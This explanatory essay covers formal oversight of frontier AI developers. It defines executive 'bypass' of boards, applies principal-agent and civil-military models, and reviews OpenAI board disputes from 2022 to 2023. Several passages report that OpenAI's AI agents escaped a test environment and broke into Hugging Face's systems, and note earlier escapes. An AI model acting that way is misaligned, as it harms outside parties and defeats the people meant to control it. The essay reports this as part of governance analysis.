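# Formal oversight of frontier AI developers when technical leaders deal directly with outside parties

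## Who formally oversees a frontier AI developer, and what counts as bypass

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Every such company is subject to formal oversight, which is supervision by a body with legal power to appoint, question, direct, stop or punish. A board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, a charity or trust chooses the board at some companies, and public officials have powers of their own. The technical leaders are the executives who direct research, training and release, and in practice they often include the chief executive. They also deal directly with outside parties such as investors, partner companies, customers, armed forces and heads of government.

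Suppose a chief executive tells a partner company in June that it may build an unreleased model into its product. The partner hires engineers and makes promises to its customers, and the board hears about it in September. The chief executive may have done what boards hire chief executives to do, or may have made a decision that belonged to the board. To tell which, we need to know who the overseer is, what it has the authority to decide, when it heard, and what it could still do by then. The same is true if the overseer is a government office and the outside party is a general.

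Most of the public evidence concerns OpenAI. The attorneys general of California and Delaware published the terms on which they let the company restructure in October 2025, and in May 2026 Elon Musk's lawsuit against it produced sworn testimony from former directors. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courthouse. The testimony is still evidence, but no court has adopted it as fact. Outsiders have less evidence about other developers, whose oversight may be better or worse than OpenAI's.

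### The overseers

The corporate board chooses the chief executive, supervises the leadership team and may replace it. In an ordinary company, the stockholders elect the directors and can remove or sue them. Anthropic argues, in the post that introduced its own departure from this arrangement, that corporate law's main accountability mechanisms therefore push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

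OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body that chooses some or all of the company's directors. OpenAI's is its nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation alone appoints the directors of the operating company, OpenAI Group PBC, and can remove them. (A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a company whose directors may lawfully weigh a stated public purpose against stockholders' returns.) The operating company also needs the Foundation's written approval for six kinds of action, including changing its mission and selling material assets. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a share of the company's directors that grows to a majority, and its trustees have no financial interest in the company.

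OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, reviews how the company develops and releases models. It may halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, by Fan and Nguyen, proposes making a security and safety committee mandatory for AI startups.

State attorneys general have an oversight role because OpenAI's parent, the Foundation, is a charity, and California's attorney general supervises charities that hold assets in the state. The Foundation must give him at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change of mission, a weakening of its own right to appoint directors or a move of headquarters out of California. He may hire experts to review such a step at the Foundation's expense. Delaware's attorney general secured separate commitments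 on appointments, mission and safety, which Delaware News (2025), the state's news service, lists. The right to notice does not include a veto, so an attorney general who objects must persuade the Foundation to change course or go to court.

The last body is the specialist government office, which in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its staff evaluate frontier models, including for capabilities relevant to national security.

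### Four powers

These bodies hold different combinations of four powers: to appoint and remove leaders, to obtain information, to approve or veto decisions, and to punish. Oversight needs all four, and any one can fail while the others still work.

The power to appoint and remove looks like the strongest an overseer has, but few overseers would dismiss a chief executive over one contract. Using it can also harm the overseer more than the person removed. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and reinstated him the same month. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who had voted to fire him, then resigned.

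Overseers need reliable information to use their other powers well. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley told the jury in 2026 that OpenAI's structure required the organisation's leaders to keep the board informed, and that this had not worked: "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us." A board in that position has the authority to dismiss anyone but lacks reliable grounds for doing so. An attorney general can face a similar problem. California's lawyers stated in the memorandum that they were relying solely on information and assurances from OpenAI. The public has even less information. According to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026), AI labs alone currently decide what outsiders learn about their safety incidents.

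The power to consent or veto applies to reserved matters, which are decisions that executives may not take without the overseer's agreement. The Foundation must approve six such matters, which cover the company's governance rules, its mission, its sale, and changes to its stock or charter that would dilute the Foundation's control. The list omits some major deals, such as a contract to supply a model to an army or a purchase of computing power worth billions of dollars. Either deal might still need the SSC's approval if it raises an issue of "safety and security", but Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published how it interprets those words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from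 industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They found it unclear who had the final decision or a veto over significant steps such as pausing development, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero.

Punishment can be too small, and it comes after the harm. Stelling and colleagues note that SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, and that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. KTVU gives OpenAI's value as $852 billion, so the maximum fine for one violation is less than one part in 850,000 of that value. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's attorney general has since opened an investigation, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile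 review of the company's first year under the memorandum. The investigation may change what executives do next time, but it came too late to stop the attack.

The SSC can halt a release but depends on others to tell it what has gone wrong in testing. Not For Private Gain found no public record of whether anyone had told the committee, before the Hugging Face attack, about earlier escapes from test environments. If nobody had, the committee could not have used its right to require safeguards in response to those escapes when doing so might have made a difference.

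### Two senses of "civilian"

Civilian oversight is formal oversight by people outside both the armed forces and the technical chain of command. The first requirement comes from constitutional practice, in which soldiers answer to ministers and legislators who are not soldiers. It applies here because armed forces are among the outside parties that developers deal with. The second requirement extends the same reasoning to engineers. People who have built something, and whose careers depend on its success, should not be the only ones to judge whether it is fit to use. A chief executive who has never served in the armed forces meets the first requirement but not the second, because chief executives are part of the technical chain of command.

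After the restructuring, the Foundation's board included an awkward case under each test. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists among the directors Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, and Altman himself. Nakasone formally passes the first test because he has left the army, though people will disagree about how independent of it a former career officer is. Altman plainly fails the second. One such member does not disqualify a board, and the memorandum requires only that a majority of the operating company's directors be independent, which excludes employees and managers. That same board decides whether any other tie compromises a director's judgement.

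The second sense is hard to satisfy, because the people who understand the technology best have mostly worked in the industry. Paul Christiano led alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) at OpenAI until 2021. He was later one of the first five trustees of Anthropic's trust, and he is now a senior adviser at CAISI. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that he would join its board and the SSC, and that in his government post he would recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. He is outside OpenAI's chain of command today, but he has now had a part in three of the overseers described above, which suggests that few people are both expert and independent enough for the role.

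### Bypass

Bypass is direct dealing that settles a matter within the overseer's remit before the overseer knows of it or can change it. Three conditions have to hold together:

1. The matter lies within the overseer's remit.
2. Nobody told the overseer in time.
3. Reversal has become costly or impossible.

If a decision falls outside an overseer's remit, an executive who makes it is doing their job, not bypassing that overseer. Remit also varies between overseers. If the Foundation's directors approve a sale in good time but the attorney general receives no notice, the sale bypasses the attorney general but not the directors.

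If the second condition is not met, the overseer had its chance to act. "In time" means that the overseer hears the relevant facts before the commitment binds. The California memorandum similarly treats a notice that omits required information as not filed. A chief executive who mentions "a partnership" to the board but leaves out that the partner will receive an unreleased model has not told the board about the model.

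Under the third condition, telling the board late is discourteous but isn't bypass if the board can still easily reverse the decision. For example, the board might learn in September of an agreement made in June and be able to cancel it with a phone call. Suppose instead that the board would have rejected the agreement in June because it expected the deal to do $200 million worth of harm, but by September the partner has built a product around the model, and breaking the agreement would cost $500 million. A sensible board would let the agreement stand. The same is true of every deal whose expected harm is less than the cost of getting out, including many that the board would have rejected if asked beforehand.

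The definition of bypass does not depend on intent. According to California Insider, Altman told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board," and said that he felt badly for the misunderstandings. His statement, even if true, does not settle whether the three conditions held on a given occasion. An executive may also lie to a board about something trivial without bypassing it.

Delegation, which can resemble bypass, is direct dealing that the overseer has authorised, can follow and can still reverse. For example, OpenAI's staff prepare models for release to customers, and the SSC reviews them before they go out. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, testified that it had twice formally asked for a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other releases, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain, which quotes him, adds that outsiders do not know when or why this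 happened. By his account, though, the overseer knew about each release beforehand and could change it.

Lobbying is an attempt to persuade a public authority, which still makes the decision. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to ask for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits. The company's motives may or may not have been selfish, but Newsom was free to ignore the request, and the letter did not change the state's power over the company.

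Whistleblowing passes information to people who can act on it and does not commit the company to anything. In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, then an unreleased OpenAI model, on Bing users in India without the required approval from a safety board. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the board as a joint body of the two companies. Microsoft denied the test, then reversed itself after a former OpenAI employee spoke out, according to a letter to Altman from Warren and Trahan, two members of Congress. The test fits the definition of bypass poorly, at least where OpenAI's executives are concerned. According to Madhyamam's summary of a *New Yorker* investigation, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead anyway, so the outside party acted without any OpenAI executive's agreement.

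### The case for leaving leaders alone

Many people who know boards well would think this apparatus reflects too much suspicion. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained to the jury in the Musk trial that directors oversee a company but do not manage it. He said they choose the chief executive, judge the results and, if necessary, find a replacement. Anthropic likewise does not expect its trust to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Directors work part-time, so a chief executive who had to clear every conversation with them would move slowly and lose partners who had other offers.

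Outsiders also have good reason to deal directly with technical leaders. A minister who asks what a model will be able to do in six months will get a better answer from a head of research than from a director who runs a bank. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, extend this argument to staff below the leadership. They wrote to the SSC that staff closest to the risks must be free to work closely with outside experts, and called this freedom "an essential safety mechanism". OpenAI says it dismissed them for breaking clear policies on sensitive information, not for speaking out, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

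Most of this seems right, and the definition of bypass leaves room for it. None of the three conditions concerns who does the talking. A head of research can brief a president for two hours without bypassing anyone, provided that nothing within the board's remit gets settled there, or that the board knew beforehand and could have said no. For deals that really cannot wait, a board can approve a range of terms in advance. Schizer himself drew a limit. Asked to assume that Altman had failed to give the board complete and reliable information, he called such conduct unacceptable. (Musk's side had by his own estimate paid him at least $300,000, and the facts he assumed were the ones its lawyer hoped to prove.)

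People still disagree about which decisions to reserve for the board. A board that reserves almost none will rarely be bypassed, because so few decisions need its approval, while one that reserves all of them will be bypassed so often that it will soon stop objecting.

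## How an overseer can keep its legal powers and lose the decision

A board can reserve a decision for itself and end up approving whatever the chief executive proposes, without anyone breaking a rule. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. The paper attributes the gap between them to unequal information. An overseer can always overrule a subordinate, but it will rarely want to if the subordinate knows much more and wants roughly the same things.

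### Who decides when one side knows more

In the model, an overseer and a leader can carry out one project or none. There are at least three candidates, which look alike until somebody investigates, and some are bad enough that neither side would pick one blindly. Each side chooses how much effort to put into investigating. The overseer learns every project's payoffs with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The leader learns the same with probability e.

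If the overseer knows, it picks its own favourite. If only the leader knows, he proposes his favourite and the overseer approves it, because it is worth, on average, a fraction α of what the overseer's own favourite would be worth, and the alternative is nothing. If neither knows, the leader says so and no project goes ahead. The leader therefore makes the actual decision with probability (1 − E)e, although the overseer always keeps the right to overrule him.

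Suppose the leader gains 1 from getting his favourite and loses e²/2 from effort e. His effort matters only when the overseer doesn't know, so he chooses e to maximise (1 − E)e − e²/2, which gives e = 1 − E. This gives the following outcomes.

| Overseer's chance of knowing (E) | Overseer decides | Leader decides | Nobody knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20% | 64% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 16% | 24% |
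| 0.9 | 90% | 1% | 9% |

Raising E from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the leader's share of decisions to a quarter of what it was. It also raises the chance that neither the leader nor the overseer is informed from 16% to 24%, because the leader looks less hard for projects when he expects the overseer to choose. That chance peaks at 25% when E = 0.5, then falls, because a very well informed overseer hardly needs the leader's research.

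In the model, the overseer checks less the more it trusts the leader and the harder he works, so a diligent and trusted chief executive gains real authority without asking for it. The overseer also checks less when it has too many matters to supervise or when a decision is urgent. If each week of checking means a week of lost sales for a product that will soon be obsolete, the overseer approves after a quick look. Aghion and Tirole add, without modelling it formally, that a leader might present a project late if the overseer would dislike it, so that there is less time for checking, although the lateness could arouse suspicion.

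The leader may also hold facts that would make the overseer's checking easier. He gains by sharing them only if the overseer's choice would give him more than a fraction e of his private benefit. In the example, that threshold is 80% when E = 0.2 and 40% when E = 0.6. The leader will therefore tend to share few facts with an overseer that knows little, which is the position OpenAI's former directors say they were in.

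Direct dealing makes this worse even if everyone is honest. A chief executive who spends an afternoon with a partner company learns what it wants, what it would pay and what it fears, and the board learns none of this unless he reports it. The meeting raises his e without raising the board's E. If he learned everything from such meetings while E stayed at 0.2, he would decide 80% of matters instead of 64%.

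### Learning too late

In the basic model, the leader cannot start a project until the overseer approves it. Aghion and Tirole also sketch a variant in which he starts without approval and the overseer can stop him later, but only at some loss. The overseer then steps in only when the project is bad enough to justify that loss.

The board that heard in September about an agreement made in June still had its legal powers but had lost the decision. In an example with numbers from outside the model, a commitment will do 30 units of harm. Cancelling it avoids that harm but causes a loss of 5 units before signature and 50 after. A board that knows this before signature cancels and is 25 units better off. If it finds out a day after signature, cancelling would leave it 20 units worse off, so it lets the commitment stand. For deals like this one, E should count only the chance that the board knows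 before signature.

The leader also does not need to hide the deal. Before signature, avoiding the harm costs 5 and the harm itself would cost 30, so a board that puts the chance of harm below one in six will not stop the deal. A leader who keeps the board unsure until the contract binds therefore gets the same result as one who hides the deal. The leader can also raise the cost of cancelling by encouraging the outside party to hire staff and announce a launch date.

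### Catching and punishing

Sometimes the leader knows what the overseer wants and does something else. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats American soldiers as agents whose obedience depends on whether civilians will catch and punish misbehaviour. In Feaver's terms, as Harnly (2021) explains in *More Is Not Always Better*, soldiers are "working" when they do a task by the civilians' criteria and "shirking" when they do it by their own preferences, however busy they are. Civilians reward working with more autonomy and punish shirking with less. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the more monitoring costs, the less intrusive it is likely to be.

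On this theory, leaders will settle matters directly with outsiders where overseers find it hardest to look and would hesitate to punish what they found. Suppose a forbidden deal is worth 10 to a chief executive, the penalty is 100, and the board catches half of such deals. If the board punishes every deal it catches, the expected penalty is 50 and he doesn't make the deal. If a large investor stands behind him and the board dares to punish only one in ten of the deals it catches, the expected penalty falls to 5 and he goes ahead, even though the board's monitoring and legal powers are unchanged.

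Closer monitoring makes soldiers behave better in Feaver's theory, but in the Aghion–Tirole model it makes the leader less willing to look for good projects. Aghion and Tirole explain that monitoring theories suit cases in which both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong, such as embezzling or cheating on taxes. Whether a partnership is a good idea is an open question, so a board that investigates every one may discourage executives from looking for more. Checking whether an executive signed a reserved matter without consent discourages only unauthorized signing, because the question has a yes-or-no answer.

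Wood (2026), in *Competition and Shirking in the Provision of Defense*, judges that more direct oversight of the American military services has had mixed results at best. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as monitoring improves and commanders see their autonomy disappearing, there should be more tacit bargaining over the resources a president will commit. A closely watched head of research could bargain the same way by telling the board that a cautious release needs twice the computing budget.

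Armies also have a norm that officers obey civilian decisions they think are mistaken. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, describes it as the principle that civilians have the right to be wrong, and says it has strained military professionalism over thirty years. A founder who believes he understands the technology better than his directors has no comparable tradition of deferring to them.

### Several overseers at once

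A frontier developer may answer to a board, a charity, an attorney general and a federal office. Many scholars of civil-military relations expect an agent with divided overseers to play them off against each other. Harnly tested this on the US Air Force and found that divided oversight did not reliably give the service more freedom.

In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, an ageing attack aircraft, and expected to save $4.2 billion by 2019. The White House agreed, but members of Congress with A-10 bases in their states objected. Congress controlled the money, so it banned the retirement by law. The Air Force had the support of one overseer, but this was of little use because another had sole authority over the decision.

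The Air Force, by contrast, failed to keep space operations for itself. Most of Congress agreed with it at first, but President Trump won Congress over, and Congress created the Space Force in 2019. The Air Force still had a good deal of freedom in carrying out the decision, because the law was only seven short pages long, specified few tasks and set deadlines years away. Harnly judges how much freedom an instruction leaves by how specific, immediate, durable and enforceable it is. A committee with a power over "safety and security", but no published definition of those words, has a similar problem with the people it instructs.

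Having several overseers can also reduce how much each one checks. If n equal owners share the benefit of oversight, each gets 1/n of it and would rather leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole show that total checking falls when the cost of effort is quadratic, as it was for the leader in the example above, though it can rise when that cost increases much more steeply with individual effort.

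### Patrols and alarms

An overseer can also leave much of the watching to others. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes "police patrols", in which Congress itself inspects agencies' work, from "fire alarms", in which people who feel wronged by an agency complain and Congress responds. Alarms take Congress less effort, and a legislature that relies on them has not necessarily abandoned its duty. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) reports that Congress has tended to favour alarms and avoid patrols, and cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's explanation that routine oversight wins members few votes. Congress still does a lot of oversight that no complaint prompted.

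Scholars disagree about how well such arrangements control experts. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins 1994) describes the dispute. One group assumes that bureaucrats will use their expertise to mislead legislators, and concludes that delegating is the same as abdicating. Another thinks oversight is enough to prevent this. *Congress in the Administrative State* (Feinstein) finds that congressional oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do, which counts against the first view, at least for agencies.

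Alarms work less well for direct dealing. Farmers know when a new rule has cost them money, but when a chief executive makes a private agreement with a partner, the only two people who know about it are pleased with it, and those it might harm have never heard of it. An alarm will usually have to come from an employee, a disappointed competitor or a journalist, often after the agreement is signed, when cancelling costs 50 in the example above. Alarms therefore work best for decisions that are easy to reverse, and the release of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can't be reversed once outsiders have copied them.

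### Friends outside

Leaders can gain autonomy without settling anything in a particular meeting. *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (Carpenter, 2020) studies American federal agencies between 1862 and 1928. Legal Planet's *Is Bureaucratic Leadership an Oxymoron?* (2012) reports Carpenter's finding that bureau chiefs were behind the parcel post, the agricultural extension service and other innovations, often succeeding despite indifference or opposition in Congress. They did this by earning a reputation for effectiveness and building networks among groups as different as farmers, academics and businesses. American Affairs paraphrases Carpenter's definition of bureaucratic autonomy as an agency's ability to pursue its agenda even when politicians and organised interests oppose it.

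If Carpenter is right, the effect of direct dealing builds up over years. A head of research might brief ministers, advise generals and reassure investors without committing the company to anything. But a board that later wanted to overrule or dismiss him would have to explain itself to all of them. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had a coalition like this in Congress.

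The political scientist Samuel Kernell disputes Carpenter's account of the Post Office, arguing that Congress wanted the reforms and let the department take the lead to hide its own backing. Carpenter has published a reply. A board that doesn't object may likewise agree with the leader or have given up, and its minutes will look much the same either way.

Aghion and Tirole suggest some ways to tell who has real authority, but warn that it is difficult to measure. One way is to count how often the overseer overrules the leader, but the leader will hold back proposals he expects the overseer to reject. The two formal delays that the chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee described are therefore hard to interpret. Another way is to look at whom people try to win over. If generals and investors who want something from a company go to its chief scientist and never to its board, they probably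 think the chief scientist decides.

### Where frontier developers break the assumptions

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed overseer approves proposals because the average one benefits it. The average proposal at a frontier developer may not. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit if it goes well and 1,000 units of harm if it goes badly. The overseer should then refuse unless the chance of harm is below about 1%. Aghion and Tirole consider a milder version in a footnote, where one of the plausible projects would do harm. An uninformed overseer can then withhold approval until the leader shows that his proposal isn't that project. So an overseer can keep its real authority even when it is uninformed.

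This only works if the overseer can verify what the leader shows it. In the model, such information is "hard", and a claim that the other side can't check is "soft". A signed contract is fairly hard, but a safety evaluation is often much softer, because the company chooses the tests, runs them and writes the summary, and a director can't quickly repeat them. A board that refuses to approve without evidence may get a longer report that it is no better able to judge.

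The model also assumes that a leader who doesn't know what a project will do recommends inaction. At a frontier developer, leaders often don't know what a new model will do, and competition pushes them to go ahead anyway. OpenAI's leaders presumably did not expect their agents to break into Hugging Face's systems. The last column of the table covers projects whose effects nobody knows, which don't happen in the model, but in practice some of them may go ahead.

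Punishment is also weaker here than in Feaver's account. Senior researchers can leave for a competitor and may take colleagues with them, while an officer who loses a dispute with the president can resign but can't take his division to a rival army. Despite their allies, Carpenter's bureau chiefs depended on Congress for appropriations. A developer raises its money from investors and customers, so an attorney general who disapproves of its conduct can't cut its budget.

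### When it makes sense not to know

Even so, an overseer can have good reasons to stay partly uninformed. In the example, suppose the overseer's favourite project is worth 1 to it. Ignoring the effort it spends, its expected benefit is 0.6 + 0.16α if it looks closely (E = 0.6) and 0.2 + 0.64α if it looks less closely (E = 0.2). Closer oversight is better unless α is above five-sixths. If the leader's choices are on average half as good for the overseer as its own (α = 0.5), it gets 0.68 by looking closely and 0.52 by looking less closely. If they are 90% as good, it gets 0.74 and 0.78, because the leader's extra effort under looser oversight benefits it more than making its own choice more often would.

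An overseer with spare time will be tempted to look into its subordinates' decisions. Aghion and Tirole note that a boss might like to promise to spend that time on something else, but nobody would believe it. Having too much work is more convincing, so in their model the boss should have more subordinates than it can comfortably supervise.

An overseer can also be well informed and choose not to intervene. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a patient superior can earn a reputation for overruling subordinates only on important matters, which preserves their initiative without keeping the superior ignorant. This seems a better model for a board overseeing frontier AI, though building such a reputation takes years and a stable membership.

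These calculations include only the overseer's own gains and losses. If a deal would make the company money and harm people with no seat on the board, directors acting for stockholders could rationally decide not to investigate. That decision is much harder to defend when the directors run a charity such as the OpenAI Foundation, whose mission is to benefit those people.

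## What OpenAI's board was not told, 2022–2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board is the best-documented case of directors who say they received important information late, in inaccurate form, or not at all. They say that in 2022 and 2023 Sam Altman did not tell them about a product launch or his ownership of an investment fund, and that he made false statements about safety reviews.

Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were directors as well as executives, so part of the board always knew what the company was doing. The complaints come mainly from directors who did not work there. By November 2023 the outside directors were Helen Toner, an AI policy expert from Georgetown University, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora.

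### The evidence and the verdict

Much of the evidence is sworn testimony. The court in Musk's lawsuit played recorded depositions by Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. Sutskever and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at the company, also testified. The main document is a 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote for the independent directors in 2023. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) mentions other documents, including some by Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. The rest of the evidence comes from interviews and journalism and was not given under oath.

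Several witnesses had interests of their own. Shivon Zilis, another former director, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies that might gain from OpenAI's troubles. But Sutskever also had some financial reason to go easy on Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records that he still has a stake in OpenAI, that its value has risen since he left, and that he thinks OpenAI is probably paying his legal fees.

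Musk claimed in the lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late, so they did not decide whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The time limit was three years. The jury did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

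Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the advisory verdict the same day. According to Fortune (2026), she said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding about time. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

A claim filed after the deadline fails whether or not it is true, so the outcome does not show whether Altman or the directors who dismissed him were right. Even a verdict on the merits might have left most of the questions below open, because jurors could have decided whether OpenAI's leaders misused a charity's assets without deciding who should have told Toner about ChatGPT.

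### ChatGPT, November 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the board learned of the launch through social media, not from the company's leaders, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). She had said the same in a 2024 podcast interview. Zilis testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", presumably after the launch, since the board hadn't known about it beforehand. This is the best supported of the complaints because two witnesses testified to it under oath.

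When ChatGPT launched, the outside party was the public, and OpenAI's staff dealt with it as they would in any product launch. The usual defence for not telling the board is that hardly anyone at the company thought the launch mattered. Staff called it a "low-key research preview", and many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. One employee told The Atlantic that colleagues had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000. GPT-3.5, the underlying model, had already been available for more than eight months.

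Given the low expectations for ChatGPT, Altman probably did not know he had anything momentous to hide, but those expectations are a weaker defense against the charge of poor reporting. They would not excuse leaving ChatGPT out if directors had asked that autumn what the company planned to release, though directors were partly at fault if they never asked.

On the day directors found out about ChatGPT's release, they could have asked OpenAI to take it down, and few people would have minded. Withdrawing it a month or two later would have been very expensive. Even withdrawing it on the first day would not have stopped competitors from noticing how much people liked it.

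### GPT-4 and the Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board (DSB) was a committee that reviewed new OpenAI models before release. Narayanan, Ji and colleagues describe it as a joint body with Microsoft, while other accounts call it internal. Lopatto reported from the courtroom that Toner said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry" and that the DSB's methods had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time. DSB approval therefore did not guarantee that a model was safe, but directors could at least check whether the DSB had approved it.

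In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the joint committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. This press account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book extract by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey that draws on insiders. Toner was less specific in a 2024 interview, saying that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes "on multiple occasions", in Silicon UK's words.

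The committee's members would have known which enhancements they had approved. If Microsoft's staff sat on the committee, Microsoft knew more about OpenAI's safety reviews than OpenAI's own directors did. The board's options depended on when Toner found out. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, directors could have insisted on the two missing approvals. After the release, they might have had to take features away from paying customers.

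Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India, also in 2022, went further, because people outside the two companies used the model. The *New Yorker* reportedly found that OpenAI had advised against the test. If so, some people at OpenAI knew of the plan beforehand. According to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, the test was one of the warning signs that led the board to dismiss Altman, so directors had heard of it by November 2023. Once they knew, they could have demanded a stricter agreement with Microsoft, but it was too late to arrange a review before the test.

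According to CryptoRank, Campbell told the court that the model itself posed no major risk, but that the precedent mattered because a company needs safety processes that it knows its people follow. That seems right, since nobody could be sure the model was harmless until someone had reviewed it, and a partner that skips one review without consequences may well skip the next.

### The Startup Fund

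Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies with money from Microsoft and other partners. In her 2024 interview, Toner said that he had not told the board this, even though he constantly claimed to be an independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. The fund's investors presumably knew who owned it, so if Toner is right, they knew more about the fund than the directors did.

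Ownership mattered because OpenAI's rules required a majority of the nonprofit's directors to be independent. Wrongly counting one director as independent could leave the board without the required majority. Colleagues who didn't know what he owned also could not judge when he should abstain.

OpenAI answered that Altman had no personal investment or financial interest in the fund. It said in February 2024 that putting the fund in his name had been the easiest way to start quickly, and that it had always meant the arrangement to be temporary. By April 2024 he no longer owned it. Even if his ownership was a formality and he gained nothing by it, the other directors should have been the ones to decide that. Once they knew, they could have told him to transfer the fund at any time.

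Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers also raised at the trial OpenAI's dealings with companies in which Altman has a stake, including the chip startup Cerebras and the fusion company Helion. These dealings are comparable to the Startup Fund only if Altman kept his stakes from the board, because directors can manage a conflict of interest they know about, for example by having the executive leave the room while they vote.

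### GPT-4 Turbo and Sutskever's memo

In 2023 a dispute arose over whether the DSB had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Murati testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the DSB. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth. Murati said she had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

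Sutskever's memo to the directors has a section headed "Lying to Mira About Jason's Opinion About the DSB", but his deposition shows that it is not an independent source for the story. All the screenshots in it came from Murati, and he had not spoken to Kwon about the matter. He testified that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB or whether Altman had wanted it to. He had thought he knew at the time, but said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

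The sworn evidence therefore supports the claim that Altman told Murati something false about the lawyers' view. It does not show that he told the board the same thing or that the model went unreviewed. David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, based his opinion of this episode on the assumption that Altman had released the model without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Most people would agree with him, but the assumption has not been proved.

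The independent directors needed only one call to Kwon to find out what he had advised, and one to the DSB to find out whether it had reviewed the model. The memo suggested people to talk to about Altman's conduct, but Sutskever could not recall discussing with the other directors whether to talk to them. The directors had complained that one executive controlled what they heard, and they were now relying heavily on another executive for information.

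Like Altman, Sutskever kept the other directors waiting for information for some of the time. He said in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". He was a director throughout that year. He sent the memo to the independent directors by a disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he learned of them.

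### Toner's seat, autumn 2023

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that portrayed Anthropic's approach to safety more favorably than OpenAI's. McCauley testified that Altman misled another director by claiming that McCauley wanted to remove Toner from the board. Sutskever, however, did at one point support asking Toner to leave, and he thought the paper was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish.

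If McCauley is right, this was the most clearly dishonest act on the list, but it did the directors no lasting harm. McCauley learned what Altman had said, and Toner was still on the board when it voted to dismiss him that November.

### What Altman, Murati and the law firm said

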